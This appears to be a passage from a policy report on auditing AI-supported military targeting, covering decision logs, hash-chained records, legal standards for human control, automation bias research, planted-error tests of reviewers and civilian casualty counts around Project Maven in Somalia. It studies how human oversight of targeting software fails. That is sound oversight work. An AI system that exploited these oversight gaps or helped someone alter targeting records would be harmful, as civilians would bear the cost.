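| Inputs | Copies of the files, with the dates of each observation and last check | Find old, missing or wrong evidence |
| Score and threshold | Every score, the threshold at the time and who set it | See whether the target barely qualified |
| Explanation and warnings | What each screen displayed, and who dismissed which warning and why | Separate what the force knew from what the officer saw |
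| Time spent | When each person opened and closed each file, and their caseload | Find decisions too quick for a real check |
| Changes by people | Old value, new value, name, time and reason | Tell a human error from a software error |
| Legal advice | The facts given to the lawyer, the advice and any conditions | Check whether the lawyer had the right facts |
| Approval | The approver, the alternatives, the casualty estimate and the reasons | Establish who decided, and on what basis |
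| Attack | Time, place and weapon, with links to later reports of harm | Connect the decision with its results |

The time field can show that a check was too short to be proper, since nobody can read a ten-page file in 20 seconds. It cannot prove that a longer check was proper, because an officer may have been on the phone for the ten minutes a file was open. Auditors also need the exact text a language model produced, because the same question may produce a different answer the next day.

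Devitt warns that after an incident, society is likely to punish the operator while the people who created and deployed the system face little accountability. In her view, a person misinformed by others is not to blame unless they kept themselves from learning the facts. The record should therefore state who set the threshold, how many cases each reviewer had to handle, and who is responsible for each automated step. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can confirm that an AI agent had permission to act, but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it.

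### Two records of one attack

Suppose the force bombs the warehouse at three in the morning, killing a guard and two patients in the clinic. Investigators find medical supplies in the rubble and no trace of rockets. The force's record might consist of these lines:

> Warehouse near supply road. AI confidence: high. Multiple sources. Legal: approved. Commander: approved, 6 May, 16:00.

From this, an investigator could not tell whether the model had misread a picture, the data was old or a person had made a mistake. The force might spend months retraining a model that had worked properly. A fuller record of the same decision could look like this:

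| 6 May | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Ranking model 3.2 scores the warehouse 71. The threshold is 80, which the operations chief set on 2 May. Inputs: drone video from 4 May; a phone call on 27 April, with a location accurate to 60 metres; a database entry based on a six-year-old observation. |
| 14:06 | An analyst changes the accuracy of the call's location from 60 metres to 6. Reason: blank. |
| 14:07 | The model raises the score to 83. The software nominates the warehouse and warns that the database entry is old. |
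| 14:08 | The same analyst dismisses the warning. New evidence: none. |
| 15:20 | A lawyer reads the summary for three minutes. It places the caller inside the warehouse. Advice: lawful if someone confirms the current use. |
| 16:00 | The commander approves the attack. The screen displays the score, the call and the word "lawful", but not the analyst's change, the warning or the lawyer's condition. |

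The investigator notices the 14:06 change, loads the saved model and restores the figure of 60 metres. The score drops back to 71, so without the change the software would not have nominated the warehouse. The caller may well have been in the clinic. The investigator also learns that nobody met the lawyer's condition, which the commander could not see. The force can now fix the screen, require a second person to check such changes, and search its other records for similar ones. The investigator must still interview the analyst to find out whether this was a typing error or an attempt to push the score over the threshold.

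With this record, the force could also truthfully tell the patients' families that it attacked because it believed a member of a rocket crew had been inside the warehouse, that a staff member had entered a location wrongly, and that nobody made the check a lawyer had asked for. It could do this without disclosing how it tracks phones.

### Keeping records safe

After an attack goes wrong, the people with the most reason to alter the record may also have access to it. The system should therefore store corrections as new entries and never overwrite old ones. Engineers can make tampering detectable with a hash, a short code that a program computes from an entry's contents. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later alters the 14:06 entry, its hash will no longer match the copy in the 14:07 entry. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes,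 so the system should send the newest one every hour to an outside body, such as the national audit office. The outside body can't read any secrets from the hash. To test the system, an auditor can alter an entry in a copy of the log and see whether the system detects the change.

Hashes cannot reveal that an entry was false when it was written, or that an attack was never recorded. To find missing records, the auditor can compare the log with flight and munitions stock records, which other units keep for their own purposes. If aircraft dropped 212 bombs and the log accounts for only 205, the force has to explain the other seven.

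Investigations may begin years after an attack, so deleting records after 90 days would destroy much of the evidence. Storing all drone video is expensive, but a force can keep the clips that people or software used, along with some footage from before and after. It should suspend deletion of all records related to an attack as soon as anyone reports civilian harm. It also needs to keep old versions of the software working, because investigators can do little with a stored score if they can't rerun the model.

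The drawback of keeping rejected nominations for auditors is that the force also keeps surveillance of people it decided not to attack. The force should keep these files from targeting staff and open them only to auditors and investigators.

Sullivan expects details of targeting software to remain classified, and considers this appropriate. But secrecy can keep information from people inside the force who need it, so legal advisers should have access to the full grounds for nominating a target. The system can log everyone who asks for a record and, if the force refuses them, the reason. An auditor can then see whether a refusal protected a source or kept a lawyer from seeing a warning.

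A supplier may run the servers that hold the evidence of its own software's errors. It might store the logs in a format that only its programs can read, or delete them when the contract ends. If the platform uses another company's language model, that company may hold some of the logs too. The contract should require the software to send each log entry immediately, in a documented format, to government-controlled storage where the supplier's staff cannot change or delete it. The contract should also let auditors run old versions of the software after the supplier has withdrawn them. To test these terms, the auditor can choose ten attacks from the previous year and ask the force to reconstruct each decision without the supplier's help. The force depends on the supplier for evidence about any decision its staff cannot reconstruct.

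## Testing whether human reviewers exercise judgement

Officials often answer concerns about AI in targeting by pointing out that a person approves every attack. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Decision records can't show whether an officer thought about a target, but an auditor can test this by giving reviewers proposals that the auditor knows are wrong and counting how many they reject. The auditor first has to decide what the human role should be.

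### Four standards for the human role

Diplomats, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed several standards, mostly with autonomous weapons in mind.

| Standard | Where it comes from | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Campaigners and some governments | People control the use of force at a speed and scale they can cope with | How much time and understanding is enough |
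| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators can exercise judgement over the use of force | What "appropriate" means |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons | The human role suits the circumstances of the attack | Which circumstances call for how much control, and who decides |
| "Ultimate human responsibility" | US Senate proposals of 2026 | Commanders or operators can understand the context, intervene and ensure lawful use | How much time and independent evidence they need |

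Human Rights Watch gives the fullest account of meaningful human control. It wants the speed and scale of operations to stay within users' cognitive capacities, and argues that people need training, information, time and suitable procedures to exercise judgement. An auditor can look for each of these, although Human Rights Watch doesn't quantify any of them.

The Pentagon's phrase is more flexible. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile can't deliberate like planners deciding whether to strike a warehouse, so one fixed rule would suit neither. But the Arms Control Association notes that "appropriate" has lacked a clear definition, and without a minimum standard, a force could call a 20-second check appropriate. The Geneva phrase has the same weakness. A 2025 draft from those talks, which Kahn and colleagues quote, also includes an instruction for states to "detect, correct or mitigate"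 automation bias as far as possible, but it doesn't specify how.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require that commanders or operators be able to understand the weapon's operational context, supervise it, stop it, ensure that its use is lawful, and get enough information about its "decision logic" to oversee it. However, the bill requires these design features only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the means to intervene only "when appropriate given system design". A supplier could build a system too fast for anyone to interrupt, then argue that interruption is inappropriate given its design. An officer could also understand the operational context, including the front line and the rules of engagement, without knowing that the database entry for a targeted warehouse is six years old.

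The Senate Armed Services Committee put similar language into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026). According to Just Security, it covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and would sort systems into two risk tiers that require different levels of judgement. Kelly's amendment would effectively override President Trump's June order to rewrite the directive (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

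The House committee's version would instead have the Pentagon extend the directive to software that recommends or materially influences decisions about force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change". The bill was still before Congress on 8 December 2026, the date of a later version of its text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

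These standards mostly concern what people are able to do. An officer who can stop an attack but never opens the evidence could satisfy much of their wording. The auditor therefore also needs to find out what reviewers do when the software is wrong.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. A reviewer might approve the warehouse as a target because the software ranks it highly, despite a recent report that it stores food. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. If no alert appears when patients queue beside the warehouse, the crew may not look for them.

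People can also reject sound advice from software, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They say the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation described a narrower conflict, in which the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. On either account, following the system more closely might have saved the passengers, so an auditor shouldn't treat every disagreement with software as good judgement.

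Reviewers may become less careful as the software improves, because someone who has seen 200 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Lyell and Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 40 of them, so 60 get through. Engineers then improve the software until only 20 in 1,000 are wrong, but the reviewers relax and catch only two of those. Eighteen get through, so civilians are still safer than before. The force then moves to a new region, where the software again makes 100 errors per 1,000 nominations. If the reviewers still catch only a tenth of them, 90 get through, 50% more than before the improvement.

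### The West Point experiment

Until recently there was little experimental evidence on how soldiers respond to AI advice. In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that over-reliance on AI depended on how much people knew about it, and that a little knowledge made it worse. Studies by Lushenko and Sparrow found that some military groups trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used. These studies did not show whether soldiers would follow bad advice more or less often than civilians.

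In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the 2024 aircraft-identification study at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

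Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each, and could usually change their answer after hearing from the AI or human adviser. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to check the advice.

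| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of the trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures control for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, and cover only trials with wrong advice. They are about twice the figures in the row above, apparently because that row also includes trials in which the AI was right. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included an AI adviser. That makes about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 that the researchers analysed, and the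 advice would have been wrong in about half of them.

The last row, which the researchers label algorithm aversion, doesn't show that cadets reject nearly half of the sound advice they receive. It seems to include cadets who were already right and had no reason to switch. If about half of the 516 trials had correct advice, cadets kept their answer in 229 out of roughly 258, and most of them had probably identified the aircraft correctly to begin with. The researchers caution that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

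The public's practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice, even if it turns out to be wrong. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

West Point's training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they did not randomly assign anyone to that training. The cadets had also volunteered for a military career, most had a technical education, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets were also more sceptical of AI, with more of them disagreeing than agreeing that it is more accurate than people, while more of the public agreed than disagreed.

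#### How far the results apply to combat

The experiment provides some evidence of how future officers treat advice they can check for themselves. Reviewing a target nomination differs in several ways, some of which probably make over-reliance more likely. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using targeting software usually sees the software's conclusion first. The experimental advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than anyone would tolerate from a targeting system, and people tend to be less alert when software is usually right. The researchers also did not test errors of omission.

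Combat could also make people more careful. A cadet who misidentifies a drawing of an aircraft loses nothing, while an officer may be thinking about the family living next to the target. But the officer may also be exhausted, angry or under orders to approve more targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that a force can cause over-reliance through procedures that tell staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, and a survey of individuals won't detect this. Their result is a reason to study training further, but a force still has to test its own reviewers on their own screens during normal shifts.

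### Signs of judgement that an auditor can observe

Just Security raises the question of how much time, information and independence operators need for their involvement to work as a safeguard. An auditor can examine how much of each operators have.

| Condition | Evidence to collect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Cases per reviewer, and minutes spent on each | Complex files approved in seconds |
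| Independent information | Which original sources each reviewer opened | Everyone relied on the software's summary |
| Authority to refuse | What happened after each refusal | Superiors overturned refusals without new evidence |
| Training | Results on realistic cases containing errors | A certificate for attending a lecture |
| Rejection rate | Rejections by reviewer, shift and type of target | Rejections fall whenever the workload rises |

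Independent information means evidence that could contradict the software. A reviewer who reads the model's summary and then asks the same model whether the summary is right has only one source. For the warehouse, independent evidence might be the original drone video, or a call to an aid organisation that knows the area. The auditor can also have some reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the software's conclusion, as the cadets did, and check whether they catch more errors than the other reviewers.

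Reviewers may not use their formal authority to refuse nominations if doing so damages their careers. Suppose reviewers refused 50 nominations last month and their commander reinstated 45, citing new evidence for only five. Reviewers would learn from the other 40 reversals not to bother refusing. The auditor should interview reviewers privately and check whether those who refused most often lost their posts. Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would let operators report concerns about a system's reliability or its screens "without fear of reprisal".

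The Senate draft also requires training in how to question, override or disengage military AI. But Just Security finds that the proposals give little guidance on how this training should address automation bias. An auditor can test whether trained reviewers catch more errors than similar reviewers still waiting for the course, instead of relying on course certificates.

#### The time budget

Simple arithmetic can show that a proper review was impossible. The average time available is

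minutes per check = (reviewers on duty × 1,440) / (nominations per day × checks per nomination)

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. With ten reviewers on duty round the clock and 1,000 nominations a day, each nomination can have 14.4 minutes. If two people must check it separately, each has 7.2 minutes.

These figures overstate the time available for each review because they assume that reviewers never stop to eat, talk to a colleague or wait for a video to load. If such interruptions take up a quarter of each shift, the averages fall to 10.8 and 5.4 minutes. Nominations also arrive unevenly. If 500 arrive within four hours, the ten reviewers have an average of 4.8 minutes for each, even without interruptions, or 2.4 minutes if two people must check each one.

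The auditor then needs to know how long a good check takes, and can measure this by having experienced reviewers work through a sample with no deadline and access to all the original evidence. Suppose they average 25 minutes per check. Checking each nomination twice would require about 35 reviewers on duty at all times. With ten, the force could properly check 288 nominations a day and would have to leave the other 712 waiting or check them badly.

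The budget gives only an upper limit on review time, because reviewers may use less time than they have. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Logs of individual decisions would be better evidence in such a dispute than a staffing calculation.

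### Planting errors to test reviewers

Suppose reviewers reject 20 of 1,000 nominations, and all 20 were wrong. The software may have made only those 20 errors, or it may have made 200, of which the reviewers missed 180. The rejection rate is 2 per cent in both cases, so auditors can't tell from it alone whether the software is good or the reviewers are inattentive.

An auditor can test whether reviewers exercise judgement by mixing nominations known to be wrong into their normal work without telling them which ones they are. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

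Suppose the auditor plants 100 false nominations and the reviewers reject 40. The catch rate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 31 to 50 per cent. The reviewers therefore probably miss at least half of such errors.

Auditors can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors among the real nominations got past reviewers. If reviewers caught 40 per cent of the planted errors and correctly rejected 20 real nominations, about 50 real nominations were wrong (20 / 0.4) and about 30 of those got through. The ends of the interval for the catch rate give a range of about 20 to 45. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the estimate is too low.

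The auditor must also include nominations that are certainly sound, because reviewers who rejected 40 per cent of everything at random would catch 40 per cent of the errors without exercising judgement. Reviewers who reject 40 of 100 false nominations but only three of 100 sound ones can tell the two apart, at least to some extent, whereas those who reject 40 of each are guessing.

#### Designing the test

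The best test cases are target nominations that the force later found to be wrong, with the names and places changed. Each should contain evidence of the error that a careful reviewer could find. If no available source shows that a building is a school, a reviewer who approves it as a target has not been careless, and the remedy is better data. The auditor should also include errors that the software does not flag, to test whether reviewers miss them.

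As in the test of data corrections, false entries are safest in a copy of the system, but reviewers who know they are being tested may try harder than usual. To reduce this effect, the force can have staff spend part of every shift on stored cases, some real and some planted, so that the test becomes routine. Planting errors in the live queue would be more realistic, but if staff failed to delete even one, an aircraft could bomb somebody's house. That risk is hard to justify when auditors can learn most of the same things from a copy.

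Planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers will start looking for them if one case in ten is false. If reviewers handle 1,000 cases a day, planting 100 among 30,000 would mean about three a day for a month. At 14.4 minutes each, the planted cases would take 24 of the 7,200 hours that ten people on duty around the clock work in a 30-day month.

Next the auditor sorts the results by type of error. The 40 rejections might break down like this:

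| Planted error | Planted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A recent map shows a school, but the database does not | 25 | 4 |
| The suspect's phone now belongs to someone else | 25 | 5 |
| The address doesn't match the building in the picture | 25 | 13 |
| The file contains a high score and no other evidence | 25 | 18 |

These reviewers mostly notice when evidence is missing but rarely look outside the file. More training in scepticism might not help much if their screens have no link to a current map. The auditor can randomly assign reviewers to get the map, more time or both, then repeat the test with new cases. The auditor needs a few hundred planted cases per group to detect modest improvements.

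Auditors can use the same method to test whether a second reviewer helps. If two people each catch 40 per cent of errors independently, and either can stop a nomination, together they catch 64 per cent. But the force may halve each reviewer's time to make room for the second check. If this reduces each person's catch rate to 20 per cent, the pair catches 36 per cent, slightly less than one reviewer with the full time. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved the target may add even less.

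Publishing individual scores would encourage officers to reject sound nominations to protect themselves. The auditor can report results by team and type of error, and leave individual retraining to supervisors. Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would create a collection of incident reports, modelled on aviation safety. It would include cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules, even if no attack followed. Wrong nominations that reviewers stop would often be such cases, and would provide material for the next test.

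### When delay costs lives

A commander may object that people die while officers read files. If a rocket crew is preparing to fire on a convoy, a 25-minute review could give the crew time to kill soldiers in the convoy and civilians on the supply road. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. An audit would have the same bias if it counted only wrongful attacks and not deaths caused by delay.

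Human Rights Watch argues, from the duty of precautions, that time pressure does not excuse a force that created it. An enemy crew about to fire creates real urgency, but a commander who orders 1,000 nominations a day from software and assigns ten people to check them is short of time by choice. The commander could add reviewers, accept fewer nominations or postpone attacks on targets that will still be there tomorrow.

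The force can also put urgent cases first. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 daily nominations concern launchers or crews that may soon fire. Two full checks of each take 2,500 of the 14,400 reviewer-minutes, which leaves time to check 238 of the other 950 just as fully, and 712 have to wait. The two reviewers can check an urgent case at the same time, but even this would be too slow for a launch only minutes away, and the law would then accept a shorter check if nothing more were feasible. The urgency of those few cases would not justify rushing the other 950.

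Waiting can still do harm, because a warehouse that nobody reviews today may supply tonight's rockets. Suppose that a tenth of the 712 waiting nominations are wrong, that a rushed check catches 40 per cent of the errors, and that a full check catches 80 per cent. Rushed checks would let through about 43 wrong nominations and full checks about 14, so rushing could lead to about 29 more attacks on the wrong people or buildings. The auditor can compare these with any attacks that the enemy launched from the waiting sites before the force reviewed them. If attacks from those sites killed many people, the force has a good reason to hire more reviewers.

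### Keeping the skill to disagree

Reviewers can only catch the software's errors if they still know how to assess a target themselves. An analyst who has spent two years confirming the boxes the software draws around lorries may forget how to search an image without them, and a new recruit may never learn. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate's draft defence bill includes a proposal from Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton for the Pentagon to study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". According to Just Security, the study would identify the roles in which these effects matter most and the conditions under which AI improves or weakens people's performance.

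Kelly's bill would also require regular tests of manual target identification. The requirement's stated purpose is to keep operators able to work when the autonomous systems fail or are unavailable. The same tests would show whether people remain skilled enough to supervise the software while it is running.

An auditor could give analysts 200 sites to classify every six months, with the software switched off. Suppose experienced analysts get 90 per cent right before the software arrives and 84 per cent two years later. The drop could reflect lost skill or harder sites, so the tests should share some cases that analysts are unlikely to remember. The auditor should report recruits' scores separately. If recruits score 70 per cent, that would not mean anyone had lost a skill, but it would mean the force was becoming less able to check its software as experienced analysts leave.

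One remedy is to have staff do a share of real work without AI advice, perhaps one shift in ten, and then compare their conclusions with the software's. This takes time, but it provides an ongoing check on both. Not every old skill is worth keeping. If software copies coordinates between maps more reliably than people do, analysts still need to recognise a wrong coordinate, but they don't need to spend a day a month copying coordinates by hand.

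### Judgement before the final approval

Before a commander sees the warehouse, other people and programs have selected the evidence, left out some sites and described the building. Dorsey and Bo warn that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort the oversight that follows. A commander can reject the warehouse as a target but may not know that the software left out the report of a clinic. Just Security likewise doubts that people have meaningful control if they approve final outputs without examining the data and intermediate steps.

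Some early uses of AI are more worrying than others. Just Security contrasts an analyst who searches satellite images with software and checks the results with harder cases, such as target nomination and the analysis of people's daily movements. The software mostly saves time if the analyst can look at the same image and see the lorry it detected. But when software classifies a man as behaving like a fighter based on six months of phone data, the analyst may have no practical way to repeat the work.

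An auditor can find out where people exercise judgement by planting errors early in a copy of the system and tracking them. Suppose the auditor gives the wrong location for a phone call in 50 cases. Analysts who open the original intercepts catch 12 of the errors, lawyers catch three, and commanders catch none, so 35 end in approval. The commanders may carefully read every word on their screens, but the summary they see has replaced the location with a statement that a rocket crew member was inside the building. Asking a more senior commander to approve the same summary would probably not help. The force would do better to give analysts more time with the intercepts and to show lawyers and commanders how accurate the location is.

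## Measuring civilian harm after strikes and tracing AI's part in it

To find out whether fewer civilians die when AI supports targeting, someone has to establish whom each strike killed or injured and then work out whether AI changed the result. Testing the data, the software and the reviewers is not enough. US investigators have seldom visited the places their forces bombed, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

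### How investigators count casualties

Suppose again that the force bombs the warehouse at three in the morning, killing a guard and two patients in the clinic next door. A drone films the strike and stays for ten minutes. Its video shows the explosion and the guard's body in the yard, but not the patients, who are hidden under a collapsed wall.

Investigators who visit the site could find the patients, identify the weapon from its fragments and check whether the warehouse held rockets, but they may arrive months later or never if the enemy still controls the town. Neighbours can tell them, by phone if necessary, who was sleeping in the clinic. Some will misremember and others will fear the armed group, so investigators should interview them separately and compare their accounts. Hospital admission records, burial registers and rescue workers' logs provide names, ages and dates. They leave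 out people whose families buried them at home, and they rarely show whether a dead man was a fighter.

Outside groups such as Airwars mostly work remotely. They collect local news, photographs, social media posts and official statements, then match the reports of harm to known attacks. Airwars rates a report "fair" if at least two credible sources describe civilian harm and a force probably acted nearby, "weak" if it has one source, and "contested" if there are competing claims about who was responsible.

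Comparing two lists of the dead can help estimate how many people both have missed. Suppose a hospital lists 60 people killed in a district, a local group lists 50, and 40 names are on both lists. The hospital recorded 40 of the group's 50, or 80 per cent. If it also recorded 80 per cent of all deaths, the total is about 75 (60 / 0.8), five more than the 70 names on the two lists combined. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. In practice it often does, because some deaths, such as those in a town centre, are more likely to come to the attention of both the hospital and the group. The true total is therefore probably higher than 75.

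The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) describes the US military's standard procedure for assessing reports of civilian harm. Staff first look for a US operation that matches the reported place and time. If they find none, they may recommend ending the assessment. Otherwise, people who took no part in the attack decide whether it more likely than not harmed civilians, and a commander can order a fuller investigation. The assessors are also supposed to identify what caused the harm. They may interview witnesses but don't have to.

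US investigations of civilian harm have often not included site inspections or interviews with civilian witnesses. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School examined 228 US investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2002 to 2015. Investigators inspected the site in 16 per cent of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. The researchers also found that US Africa Command interviewed no civilian witnesses in its handling of 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019.

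### Official and independent counts in Somalia

The United States has carried out strikes in Somalia since 2007, mainly against the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab. By December 2025, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimated that the strikes had killed 91 to 167 civilians, counting only reports that Airwars rated fair or the US military confirmed. The military had confirmed five deaths, so the independent estimate was 18 to 33 times the official one. Adding the weak, contested and discounted reports would raise the estimate to between 244 and 407.

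Official counts can change long after an attack. On 1 April 2018, a US aircraft bombed a vehicle near the town of El Buur, and Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted killing a woman and a child. The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's investigation, in which investigators acknowledged both deaths but found that the force had followed its standard procedures. After civil society groups sent more information, Africa Command re-examined the video with new methods, interviewed more people and accepted that a teenage boy had also died. The third death appears in the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025, seven years after the strike.

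#### Why each count may be wrong

Africa Command told The Intercept that it lacked access to witnesses in al-Shabaab strongholds but could assess reports by other methods. Video, however, is poor evidence of who was a civilian. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who led US special operations forces in Africa, said the military treated every man of fighting age as a legitimate target if he was with suspected al-Shabaab members in a place it considered supportive of them. Under that rule, a farmer killed alongside suspected members would count as a militant.

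Matching reports to attacks can also go wrong. In 2024 Africa Command closed five reports of civilian harm, four of them because it could not connect the report to any military action. Some of those reports may have been false, but the CIA also carries out strikes in Somalia, which it neither confirms nor denies. An assessor who checked only the military's own flights would find no match for a report of a CIA strike.

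Independent counts of one country's strikes can include strikes by another. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) found that Airwars' total of declared and alleged US strikes rose from 20 in 2022 to 47 in 2023, mostly because alleged strikes rose from 7 to 32. Strikes that the United States had declared rose from 13 to 15. In 13 of the contested cases, no source had directly named the United States. Airwars had inferred its involvement from Somali officials' references to "international partners", who by then could have been Turkish. Airwars' director, Emily Tripp, replied that broad criteria bring possible cases to light, and that governments can then clarify whether they were involved. Later in 2024, Airwars added a category for unknown international forces.

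The US military has made the same complaint about Amnesty International. According to the Department of Defense's *Military Officials Dispute Amnesty International Allegations of Civilian Casualties*, an official said that in three of the eight cases Amnesty first alleged, Africa Command had no aircraft that could have been involved. Amnesty's published report alleged five cases.

Local sources may report fighters as civilians, by mistake or deliberately. They can also miss deaths, especially in villages without journalists or internet access. An independent count can therefore be too high in some districts and too low in others.

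#### Closer agreement in Yemen

Official counts and Airwars' counts are closer when they cover the same strike. In April 2025 the United States bombed Yemen's Ras Isa port. The United States officially accepts that 80 civilians died, while Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) gives a minimum of 84. For a strike in Sanaa that month, the official count of five is higher than Airwars' initial count of three to four.

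For the whole 2025 campaign in Yemen, however, the military accepts 153 deaths, while Airwars counts at least 224. The military's total covers three incidents, with 15 more still under assessment, and Airwars' total covers at least 30. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from incidents that the military has not finished assessing or has not assessed at all, and its total is not an estimate of everyone who died.

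Even the official total needs checking. For a strike near Saada, the report's table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, but its text reverses the two numbers. If the text were right, the total would be 132 deaths, not 153. An official who spoke to The Intercept also put the deaths at 68, so the mistake is probably in the text.

### Before and after Maven in Somalia

Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle, a base for US special forces in Somalia, in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's history of the project. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and after that date. The Intercept also published the analysis, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures in the first, second and fourth rows below.

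| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Both the number of strikes and the average number of civilians killed per strike increased. If strikes had continued to kill an average of 0.39 civilians, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

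#### Other possible causes

Looser rules are the most obvious rival explanation. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Bolduc said the change led to strikes the military would not have carried out before. The government also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Amnesty counted 34 US strikes in 2017 after the designation, more than in the previous five years combined, so the surge began before Maven arrived.

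Shabibi's "before" period combines about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. An analyst could partly separate the effect of the new rules from that of Maven by comparing those nine months with the period after Maven's arrival. The result would be very uncertain, though, because there were so few strikes in those nine months.

The increase in strikes is harder to classify. It may have had nothing to do with Maven, but Maven is partly meant to find more targets. If the software led to some of the extra strikes, the deaths they caused are part of its effect, and an analyst who measured only harm per strike would miss them.

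The targets may also have changed. Al-Shabaab could have moved its fighters from camps into towns, or US forces could have hit the isolated camps first. Either would raise harm per strike without any change in the software. To check, an analyst could compare strikes on the same type of target in similar places, such as vehicles on rural roads.

Better reporting could also make harm appear to rise. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, gathered much of the pre-2019 data, which Airwars later took over and refined. Researchers could search local news from 2016 as thoroughly as news from 2019 and see whether the gap narrows. They should also separately analyse the strikes the United States has declared. An undeclared strike may enter the records because someone reported dead civilians, so a larger share of undeclared strikes would raise the apparent rate of harm.

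#### What "no evidence that it reduced harm" means

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia, which is a fair description of the figures. Advocates of the technology predict that civilian harm will fall, but it rose by every measure in the table. The conclusion helps rebut claims that Maven's early years prove AI spares civilians.

These figures don't establish that Maven caused the rise, or even that it failed to help. If "1 in 7" means 9 of the 64 strikes and "more than 1 in 5" means 31 of the 153, the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about six percentage points. Allowing for chance, the underlying change could be anywhere from a fall of four points to a rise of 17. If nothing else had changed, that range would make it unlikely that Maven had halved the rate. But looser rules could have raised the rate enough to hide an improvement from Maven.

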